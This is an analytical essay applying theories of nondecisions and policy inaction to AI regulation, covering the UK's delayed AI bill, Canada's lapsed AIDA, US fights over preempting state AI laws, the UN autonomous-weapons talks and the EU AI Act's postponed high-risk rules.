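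In *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), Wolfinger agreed with Frey that Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures were unsatisfactory and that analysts who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power. Wolfinger insisted that nobody had denied the second point, since one of Dahl's three measures of influence counted proposals that passed without opposition. That measure would still miss a proposal that nobody dared to make.

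Four years later, in *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued instead that Bachrach and Baratz had put two things under one name, covert control by particular people and a general mobilization of bias. Bias can work against the interests of the people in charge, which the 1970 definition rules out. Debnam thought the ordinary study of decisions could handle everything useful in the concept of nondecisions.

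Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that Debnam had missed their theory. They argued that in a reasonably stable political system, the people who mainly exercise power are those who shape or reinforce its norms, precedents, institutions and procedures. Researchers who study decisions take these as given and so never ask who keeps them in place. Bachrach and Baratz also accused Debnam of contradicting himself by calling nondecisions observable in one place and unobservable in another. In a footnote, they conceded that their idea of an interest, which depended on what people felt, was probably too narrow for cases where nobody dissents.

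An analyst can study both the individual acts that block a bill and the bias in the procedures that allow them. Senator Cruz's objection to the Hawley bill was one person's act on a known date. The Senate procedure he used has a built-in bias, and it would have worked the same way against a bill he liked. The record of that day is evidence of the objection, but identifying the bias requires looking at how the procedure treats many bills and who defends it when somebody proposes a change.

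### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best attempt to answer Wolfinger's objections. Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution as an issue much later or less effectively than others. As Lukes describes the study, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences. This rules out the simplest explanation for silence, that the quiet cities had less to complain about.

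He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, and Gary did nothing until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it acted, no strong party.

Crenson identified three stages in Gary's handling of air pollution. For a long time nobody raised the issue, because people anticipated how US Steel would react. Activists then raised it and got nowhere for several years. When the city finally acted, largely because state or federal authorities threatened to, US Steel's position influenced the ordinance's contents. The company took almost no visible part throughout. One activist recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing, so the campaigners had no opponent. "If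 only there had been a fight," he said, they might have achieved something.

To check whether the pattern held elsewhere, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a lively issue where industry had a reputation for power, and industry's silence made it even less likely to become one. He argued that the issue was generally hard to raise because the cost of controls falls on a few companies, which resist strongly, while the benefit is spread thinly over everybody and gives party leaders little to trade. Issues also competed for attention, and air pollution tended to get little where business development was a prominent topic.

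The study meets both of Lukes's conditions. East Chicago gives reason to expect that Gary would have acted earlier under different circumstances, and US Steel's reputation supplies a mechanism. But the two cities differed in both the number of steel companies and the strength of the party, which makes their effects hard to separate. Across the larger sample of 51 cities, a strong party generally held the issue back. Where industry had a reputation for power, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because party leaders could use it to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and a dominant company, so by this pattern its party should have helped the issue, and most of the explanation has to come from US Steel.

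Baldwin's objection that cleaner air might have meant fewer jobs is more serious, and the comparison with East Chicago does not remove it. Residents of a one-company town have more to lose when an employer cuts back than residents of a town with several employers. Gary's people may have wanted clean air just as much and judged it too risky to ask for. US Steel's position in the town would still help explain their silence, but that differs from the company suppressing a demand. Evidence on whether residents feared layoffs, and whether executives had encouraged that fear, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

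It is also debatable whether US Steel exercised power at all during the years when nobody spoke up. *power and luck* (2012) discusses the political scientist Keith Dowding's claim that those who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful. On that view the company was lucky in the early years, but hardly in the later ones, when it answered campaigners evasively. Debnam similarly thought that inaction concerns community power only if someone intended it. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the 51 cities had become little more than statistical artifacts. An explanation of why Gary had no ordinance can leave the question of power open, but anyone who wants to blame US Steel has to settle it.

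Lukes warns that Gary is an easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, and they would plausibly choose clean air if they could. But people sincerely disagree about whether, say, a licence requirement for powerful AI models would make them better off, so an analyst of AI policy can seldom take for granted what they would choose if they could. It may help to watch what people do when the apparatus of power relaxes, as Lukes suggests, citing Czechoslovakia in 1968. On a smaller scale, if a company drops its opposition or a hostile committee chair retires, and the supposedly suppressed demand still doesn't appear, it was probably never there.

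### Possibility and remit

Governments fail to do an unlimited number of things. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) narrows these down with a "possibility principle", taken from work on how to choose negative cases for comparison. For any issue, the analyst discards extreme and unprecedented options, keeps those that decision-makers could realistically have taken, and counts doing nothing as inaction only in relation to that range. In the paper's example, a government lets social services shrink by not adjusting them for inflation. This is inaction because adjusting them was a realistic alternative. The government's failure to abolish all social services overnight needs no explanation, because that was never a realistic option.

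In an AI case, the best evidence of a realistic alternative is a draft text, an official promise or a similar rule adopted by another government. A newspaper column calling for a worldwide halt to AI research is weak evidence. The evidence also has to date from the time of the inaction. A regulator could not have required a testing method in 2023 if researchers only invented it in 2026.

The issue must also fall, at least potentially, within somebody's remit. McConnell and 't Hart count both a body's formal powers and what politically relevant people regard as its responsibility. A government may have no legal power to stop a foreign trial of one of its citizens, but if the public presses it to intervene, its inaction is still worth studying because it could have used diplomatic channels. Where people dispute who is responsible, the analyst should record the dispute as part of the case. McConnell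 and 't Hart also recommend dividing a policy into parts, since a government can be active on one and inactive on another. Otherwise an official can answer a complaint about one missing rule by listing everything else the ministry has done.

A case that passes these tests is policy inaction. To be a nondecision, it must also involve a blocked demand or, under Frey's procedure, both a good reason to expect a demand and something that kept that demand from being made.

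### Five kinds of inaction

After establishing inaction, the analyst asks why it happened. McConnell and 't Hart distinguish five types of inaction and offer their drivers as plausible explanations, not as hypotheses to test. They don't list the evidence that would tell the types apart, but each driver implies some.

| Type | Why nobody acts | How decision-makers regard the alternative | Evidence that points to it |
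|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | They choose to wait, or to protect another goal | Keep it off the agenda, perhaps for now | A draft on hold; papers that weigh the costs or name a condition for going ahead; action once the condition is met |
| Ideological | They believe that government should stay out | Out of bounds | The same refusal on similar issues, even where action would be cheap and popular |
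| Imposed | A powerful actor or institution will not agree | Cannot win approval | A sponsor, a text and an identifiable blocker; a new attempt when the blocker leaves or gives way |
| Reluctant | They lack money, staff or a tool that works | Cannot work in practice | Budget requests, feasibility studies and pilot projects; action once the means arrive |
| Inadvertent | They do not notice the problem | Not in view | No papers at senior level; warnings that stopped lower down; quick action after an accident or a news story |

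The best evidence is usually what happens after the supposed cause of a delay disappears. If a minister blames a lack of staff and then leaves new staff idle, the delay was not reluctant. Public explanations are weaker evidence, because officials have reason to describe a calculated delay as a reluctant one. Who gained from the delay does not identify its type either, since a company can profit as easily from a regulator overlooking an issue as from a deal.

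Calculated waiting can be hard to tell from procrastination. McConnell and 't Hart draw on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described how people under pressure put off decisions, pass responsibility to others and pay attention only to information that favours the status quo. A regulator that is waiting for evidence will normally have commissioned some and said what result would change its position. One that is procrastinating tends to open another consultation on questions the last one answered.

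When inaction is inadvertent, it also matters whether the body could have known about the issue. Lukes contrasts two cases: a drug company that sells a dangerous product without checking its safety, and cigarette companies before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. He would attribute power to the drug company because it could have found out about the danger. A regulator that overlooked an AI risk after researchers had published warnings about it is in the same position as the drug company.

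McConnell and 't Hart admit that their types of inaction overlap and that people will contest the labels. If a lobby blocks a reform, the government's inaction is imposed but also intended, since ministers chose not to fight. They also see no reason to assume in advance that action is better than inaction, since a calculated delay may turn out to be good policy.

### Britain's promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the British election of July 2024 promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year, mainly to turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing with the government's AI Safety Institute into legal duties.

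In February 2025 newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June newspapers reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. At the start of 2026 the government had still not published a bill, and testing was still voluntary.

The case easily passes the tests of possibility and remit. The European Union had adopted duties for the same companies in 2024, ministers had promised to act, and Parliament can legislate for companies that offer models in Britain. Parliamentarians also demanded rules. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private bill on AI regulation in March 2025, and by December more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Private bills rarely become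 law unless the government gives them time in the House of Commons, so ministers could keep the issue from a vote without opposing it. For the campaigners, the outcome was therefore a nondecision.

Four of the five types fit badly. Labour had a Commons majority of more than 150, so no domestic opponent could have imposed the delay. The institute was already testing models, so a lack of means doesn't explain the delay. Nobody could have overlooked a manifesto promise. An ideological objection to regulation is hard to reconcile with the promise, though a government's convictions can change in office.

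That leaves calculated inaction. Ministers reportedly delayed to protect relations with Washington and Britain's appeal to AI companies. The reports relied on unnamed sources, so this classification is only probable. Proof that American officials had threatened retaliation would move the case towards imposed inaction. The government's reason for delay also changed between February and June, from waiting to see what Washington does to waiting to draft a bigger bill. A government that changes its reason before the first condition has been met may simply prefer not to legislate.

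### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada got much closer to a decision. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the third part of Bill C-27, whose other parts would have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, a term the original text left for later regulations to define. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to committee.

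Critics there complained that the ministry had drafted the act without public consultation, and some civil society groups wanted it taken out of the bill. The minister proposed extensive amendments that autumn. The committee began working through the clauses in the spring of 2024 and got stuck on the privacy parts, which came first. From late September, a dispute over unrelated government documents took up most of the House's time. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was prorogued. This ended the session, and every unfinished government bill lapsed. Parliament did not sit again before the spring election.

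Possibility and remit are again easy to establish, since the government had a full text before the House and relied on its power over interprovincial and international trade. The obstacle is harder to describe, because prorogation stopped bills on every subject and there is no sign that Trudeau chose it to stop this one. In Debnam's terms, the end of the session was a bias in the procedure rather than covert control. It counts as a nondecision under Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 account but does not fit their 1970 definition well, because nobody made a decision against the act's supporters.

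It is also unclear whether prorogation changed the outcome. After two and a half years the committee had not reached the AI provisions, and the government had no majority to force them through, so the act might have died at the next election anyway. Lukes distinguishes between a cause being at work and a cause changing the outcome. When two causes are each enough to produce a result, both are at work, but neither changes the outcome. Anyone arguing that Canada lost its AI law because of the resignation would have to show that the committee was on course to finish, and its pace suggests it was not.

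The type of inaction also changed over time, so a single label would not fit the whole period. Up to January 2025 it was mostly imposed by a stalemate in the committee and the House. After the election it became a choice. The new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and the government did not bring the act back that year. This later inaction looks calculated, and partly ideological if the same preference appears in other areas of policy.

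Comparing Canada and Britain, as Crenson compared two cities, weakens the popular explanation that Canada failed to pass an AI law because it had a minority government and a jammed Parliament. Britain had neither problem and also ended 2025 without a law. Parliamentary weakness is therefore not necessary for this result, but it may still have mattered in Canada, since different causes can lead to the same outcome. Two cases are too few to say more.

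### A rule that nobody sought

No law in the United States requires people to disclose that a chatbot wrote their letter of condolence, and nobody appears to have asked for one. In principle, a legislature could take up the matter. Since 2019, California has barred people from using undisclosed bots to mislead others in order to sell them something or influence their vote. But requiring disclosure in private letters would go much further, without precedent and against serious free-speech objections, so it hardly passes the possibility test.

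Frey's procedure gives the same result. There is some reason to expect complaints, because people can feel insulted when they learn that a machine wrote words of sympathy. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University sent students a message about the shooting at Michigan State University and acknowledged at the bottom that ChatGPT had helped write it. Students protested, and the office apologized. The students had taken their grievance openly to the body that could deal with it, so they had little reason to go to a legislature as well.

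There is no evidence of an obstacle either. No committee held up a bill, and no AI company is known to have lobbied on the subject. There is also no evidence that the industry's reputation kept people quiet, as US Steel's may have done in Gary. If it had, the demand should appear in countries where AI companies are weak, and there is no sign of it there.

A finding that nobody raised an issue is only as reliable as the search behind it. The analyst should list the places searched where a demand would have been recorded, such as bill databases, petitions, consultation responses and the programmes of consumer groups, and give the dates the search covered. If somebody later starts a campaign and it stalls, the issue no longer counts as unraised from that date, and the analyst should look for a veto point.

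## How action is stopped or put off without a vote against it

Most bills that fail in a legislature never lose a vote. They stall in committee, leaders don't schedule them, or they get stuck in a dispute over procedure, and each of these leaves different evidence. Officials can also postpone a law's start date after it passes, as the European Union has done with its rules for high-risk AI.

### Mechanisms and their traces

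The simplest way to stop a proposal is to leave it off the agenda. The Speaker largely decides which bills reach the floor of the US House of Representatives, and the majority leader does the same in the Senate. Committee chairs in both chambers decide which bills get a hearing. None of them has to give a reason. The bill's official history then ends with its referral to a committee, which is weak evidence that anyone blocked it, because thousands of bills end that way and many of their sponsors never expected more.

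A dated request that a leader refused is much better evidence. In September 2026 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, introduced a year earlier, to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported their letter and said Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. House members can get around a Speaker with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it. If a bill's declared supporters won't sign, the leaders' hold over their members is part of the explanation. If nobody starts a petition, the claim that the bill had a majority remains a guess.

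Veto points add up. An ordinary federal statute has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then agreement between the chambers on one text, then the president's signature. In the Senate most bills need 60 votes out of 100, because opponents can otherwise keep the debate going. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill has a 70 percent chance at each of the six stages and that the stages are independent:

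0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

The bill would probably pass any one stage, but opponents need to block it at only one, so it fails about seven times in eight. Its real chance of passing is somewhat better, because a bill that is popular in one chamber tends to be popular in the other.

A veto usually leaves a record, such as a failed motion to end debate, an objection in the Congressional Record or a written threat from the White House. But people also act on vetoes they expect. Leaders seldom give floor time to a bill that the president has promised to reject, so a bill may stall at one stage because of an expected veto at a later one. Comparing drafts helps identify the expected opponent, because sponsors often cut whatever that opponent dislikes.

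Committees can also stall a bill while they argue over which of them has jurisdiction. AI touches commerce, national security, employment and copyright, so several committees can claim an AI bill, and the Speaker may refer it to all of them. Signs of a dispute include multiple referrals, competing bills from different committees and proposals for a new committee. It's hard to infer motives from these signs, since a chair who insists on jurisdiction may be defending real expertise, or may dislike the bill and not want to say so.

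Under a consensus rule, any participant can stop a proposal, and few have to reject it openly because they can ask for another change instead. Readers can trace this in successive drafts, where verbs become weaker and new qualifications appear.

Governments can accept voluntary promises when others are asking for a law. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release. The promises did not prevent regulation. Three months later President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and the requirement lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To show that a promise displaced a law, an analyst needs to find officials citing the promise as a reason to wait. Johnson came close in September 2026 when he said that the leading AI companies "don't need the government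 to tell them to slow it down," according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

Finally, one body can bar another from acting. In the United States, this usually happens through preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Some federal laws set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, while others prevent states from going further. Preemption is the easiest of these mechanisms to trace, because someone has to write it down and win votes for it.

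### The ban that the Senate removed

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. One clause would ban the enforcement of state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said soon afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

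The ban's sponsors had put it in the tax bill, which did not need 60 votes in the Senate. The tax bill was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass with a simple majority. Each provision of a reconciliation bill has to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such rules, let it stand.

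The ban still needed the support of a majority of senators. Large AI companies and investors had lobbied for it, but forty state attorneys general from both parties and several Republican senators opposed it. One of those senators was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted such laws, then abandoned it a day later. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause. Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, and the states kept their AI laws.

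The margin of the July vote overstates the opposition to the ban on state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, because once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded vote for a measure that was going to fail. A researcher who counted wins and losses, as Dahl did in New Haven, would list 99 defenders of state AI laws. By November Republican leaders were trying to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. They could not find enough support, and the text that Congress published in December did not include it. This second attempt ended without a vote, so it fits the definition of a nondecision much better than the July vote does. In this case, the people whose demand failed wanted less regulation.

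### The White House acts on its own

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, days after the defence bill came out without the ban. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some broadband money. Judges could stop any of these measures if states sued, and a state law stayed in force until a judge blocked it. New York's governor signed a safety law for frontier developers later the same month.

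Deterrence is harder to trace than a ban, because when a state legislator drops a bill to protect a grant, the only record is a bill that didn't pass. The evidence is better than usual in Utah, where the White House sent the state Senate a memo in February 2026 opposing a Republican's bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans. The bill did not pass. The memo shows who opposed the bill and when, but not that it would otherwise have become law. Proving that would take evidence from the Utah senators who had been ready to vote for it.

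The December order also called for a draft of a federal law, and the White House published a framework of recommendations on March 20, 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on how companies develop AI while leaving states their general laws and their protections for children. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, and to leave the copyright dispute over training data to the courts. Only Congress could carry out the recommendations, and in the meantime the state laws stayed as they were.

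In May, Trump reportedly called off an executive order on AI shortly before he was due to sign it. An unsigned order has no number or official text, so press reports are the only evidence, and they deserve less weight than a recorded vote. At the start of June he did sign an order, under which developers could volunteer their new frontier models for review by federal agencies.

### A three-year version

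On June 4, 2026, days after the order on voluntary reviews, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page text would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI.

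A document from Trahan's office named some of the laws affected. California would lose part of its law on watermarks and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could enforce the federal replacement. The draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

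Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft replaced the laws it removed with duties for developers. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and explain whether its models could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year.

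The sponsors needed a House majority and 60 senators, but Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would limit how far state laws could go instead of setting a minimum for them. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

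The June draft did not come to a vote. In July a smaller stand-alone bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The state laws that the draft would have displaced remained in place, including some that had not yet taken effect.

### A decision to produce inaction

The 2025 clause would have stopped all fifty state legislatures from making their own AI laws. It imposed no duty on any developer and gave no federal agency anything to enforce, yet it needed the same votes as a law that did either.

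A federal ban on state AI laws would have reversed the usual effect of gridlock. When Congress does nothing about AI, the states stay free to regulate it, so the veto points that stop a federal safety law also stop a federal ban. Had the ban passed, the same veto points would have made it hard to repeal. A majority that wanted to repeal it in its third year would have had to get a new bill through both chambers and past the president, while the models changed every few months. In Hacker's terms, the ban would have stopped the states from layering new rules on old ones, leaving drift or conversion of older laws as the likely outcomes.

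Supporters of blocking state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them had a serious argument. A model trained in one state is sold in all of them, so a strict California law can in practice set the rule for Texas, whose voters elected none of the people who wrote it. Small companies also struggle more than large ones with fifty sets of requirements. But a single federal standard would address both problems as well as having no rules would, so the disagreement comes down to whether Congress would pass one. Congress's record since 2023 gave opponents good grounds for doubt, and the June 2026 draft met part of their objection by including a standard in the same bill.

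The ban in the June draft would have expired after three years, so its supporters would have needed to win another vote to keep it. If Congress had done nothing in 2029 or 2030, the subject would have returned to the states. Without an end date, the ban would have continued unless its opponents won a vote.

### September 2026 and the elections

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent break-ins by AI agents in their letter. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were promoting a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. By then there were enough proposals on the agenda, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted immediate action.

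Johnson controlled the House schedule, the Republican leader John Thune controlled the Senate's, and any bill they let through still faced the 60-vote threshold and then the president. Trump wrote that talk of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive while he remained opposed to regulation. The House then left until after the election. The demand, the refusal and the delay all entered the public record within about a week, which is rare. It is less certain that Johnson's schedule changed the outcome, since Thune or Trump could still have blocked a bill that passed the House that month.

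After the Democrats won on November 3, the argument moved to who should lead. Senator Ruben Gallego had already filed a resolution in September for a Senate select committee on AI, a temporary committee with the power to subpoena company executives. Hickenlooper (2026) complained in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked for a plan on the first day and suggested a select committee to work alongside the existing ones. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and a larger role for the existing committees in overseeing the industry. In the House, Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Trahan and Obernolte circulated a revised outline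 of the FRONTIER Act that would put an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department.

Turf fights between congressional committees may explain why no single AI bill has become the one to amend, but disagreement over policy is also an obstacle. Members objected to preemption on the day the June draft appeared, and the president opposed regulation whichever committee wrote it. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) relays a New York Times report that the slow pace of legislating and battles between committees were holding the bills back, but goes too far in saying that turf, and not policy, is the obstacle.

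New committees have a mixed record as a remedy. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change without the power to write legislation. The House passed a climate bill in 2009, but a regular committee had written it, and the Senate never voted on it. When Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer sought AI legislation in 2023, he tried to go around the regular committees by holding nine closed forums for company heads, researchers and civil society groups. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 left bill-writing to the committees.

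Even with 56 Senate seats, the most Hickenlooper expects, the new Democratic majority would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and 11 to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. In a Cato Institute post, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) infers that only light regulation can become law before the next presidential election. Londono favours light regulation, but the inference holds as long as Trump keeps to his position. A president who wants preemption could also agree to sign a bill in exchange for it, which would make a bill like the June draft more likely than either a strict standard or a bare ban.

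As of December 5, 2026, Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal safety standard. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes them first. California's frontier safety law and developers' own frameworks still apply, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Bills introduced and bills enacted

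The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, the last full year, of which 145 (12 percent) became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures passed that year, in 38 states, so the total depends on what each group treats as an AI law.

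Zero out of 150 looks like proof of obstruction, but Congress passes very few bills on any subject. It enacted 274 laws in those two years from roughly 16,000 bills, or about 1.7 percent. At that rate 150 bills would produce

150 × 0.017 ≈ 2.6

laws. If each bill had an independent chance, Congress would pass none of them about 8 percent of the time. The AI count is therefore low but not extraordinary, and it cannot show on its own that anyone singled out AI. Members often introduce near-copies of one another's bills, and large bills such as the defence bill absorb others, so the true comparison is looser still. States pass a far larger share of all their bills than Congress does, which accounts for some of the gap between the two.

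In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, the procedure under which one senator had blocked the Hawley bill in 2023. The act was narrow, the victims it protects were easy to identify, and it did not override state AI laws. Proposals on frontier models have had none of these advantages.

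### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the 128 countries that have ratified the treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can prevent an agreement. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution on these weapons, with 166 countries in favor and 3, including Russia, against.

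The deadline was a review conference that opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day and that Russia blocked the agenda. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed that members start negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first supported a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen countries wanted one within a year.

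| Point in the conference | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
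| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Members had already used the phrase "consider and formulate" in 2023, when they gave an expert group a mandate that avoided the question of whether the result would be binding. An opponent at a consensus meeting can often win by proposing language that everyone has accepted before.

Members eventually agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might focus on what it lacked. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

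Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the last meetings took place behind closed doors. But his account of the drafts is specific, and the Associated Press report carried by ABC News confirms the outcome. He describes Russian objections to particular words on the final night, and says that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. He also accuses the United States of weakening the text earlier, but gives fewer details. It is safe to say that Russia blocked the word "negotiate", but the evidence for dividing the rest of the blame is weaker.

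The outcome closely fits Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 definition of a nondecision, because identifiable governments kept a widely supported demand from reaching a decision. But Russia and the United States formally joined everyone else in adopting the final text, so a researcher who looked only at the vote would find unanimity.

One argument for the consensus rule is that treaties bind only the countries that join them, so a ban that the main military powers reject would leave their weapons untouched. In reply, campaigners point to the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which governments negotiated outside the convention after it failed to produce a ban. Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty, but many other countries joined and destroyed their stockpiles, so a majority that negotiates its own treaty could still gain something. In the meantime,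 the general laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use, but they contain no specific rule on how much control a person must keep over a machine that chooses its own targets.

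## When a start date is moved: the EU's rules for high-risk AI

A legislature can change the date on which a law it has passed begins to apply. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after three years of work, and gave its parts different start dates. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026 for one group of systems and August 2, 2027 for another. Six days before the first date, a new regulation came into force that postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

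### What the high-risk rules require

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, and the European Commission's web overview, *AI Act*, gives examples including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a surgical robot, that already needs an independent safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

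Companies that sell high-risk systems have to control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, explain the system to buyers, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, lists these duties article by article. Sellers also need a quality management system and must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements, before the system goes on sale. For instance, a company that makes CV-sorting software would have to examine its data for bias and design the software so that a recruiter can overrule its ranking.

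### Why the rules were not ready

The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. If a company follows them, the authorities presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. A company can comply without them, but it must then show that its own methods are good enough.

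The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. Even if the drafters met that target, companies would get the standards after the duties had begun.

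The first standard, on quality management, came out just before the original start date. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on July 30. It gained legal effect only on October 14, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development later in October.

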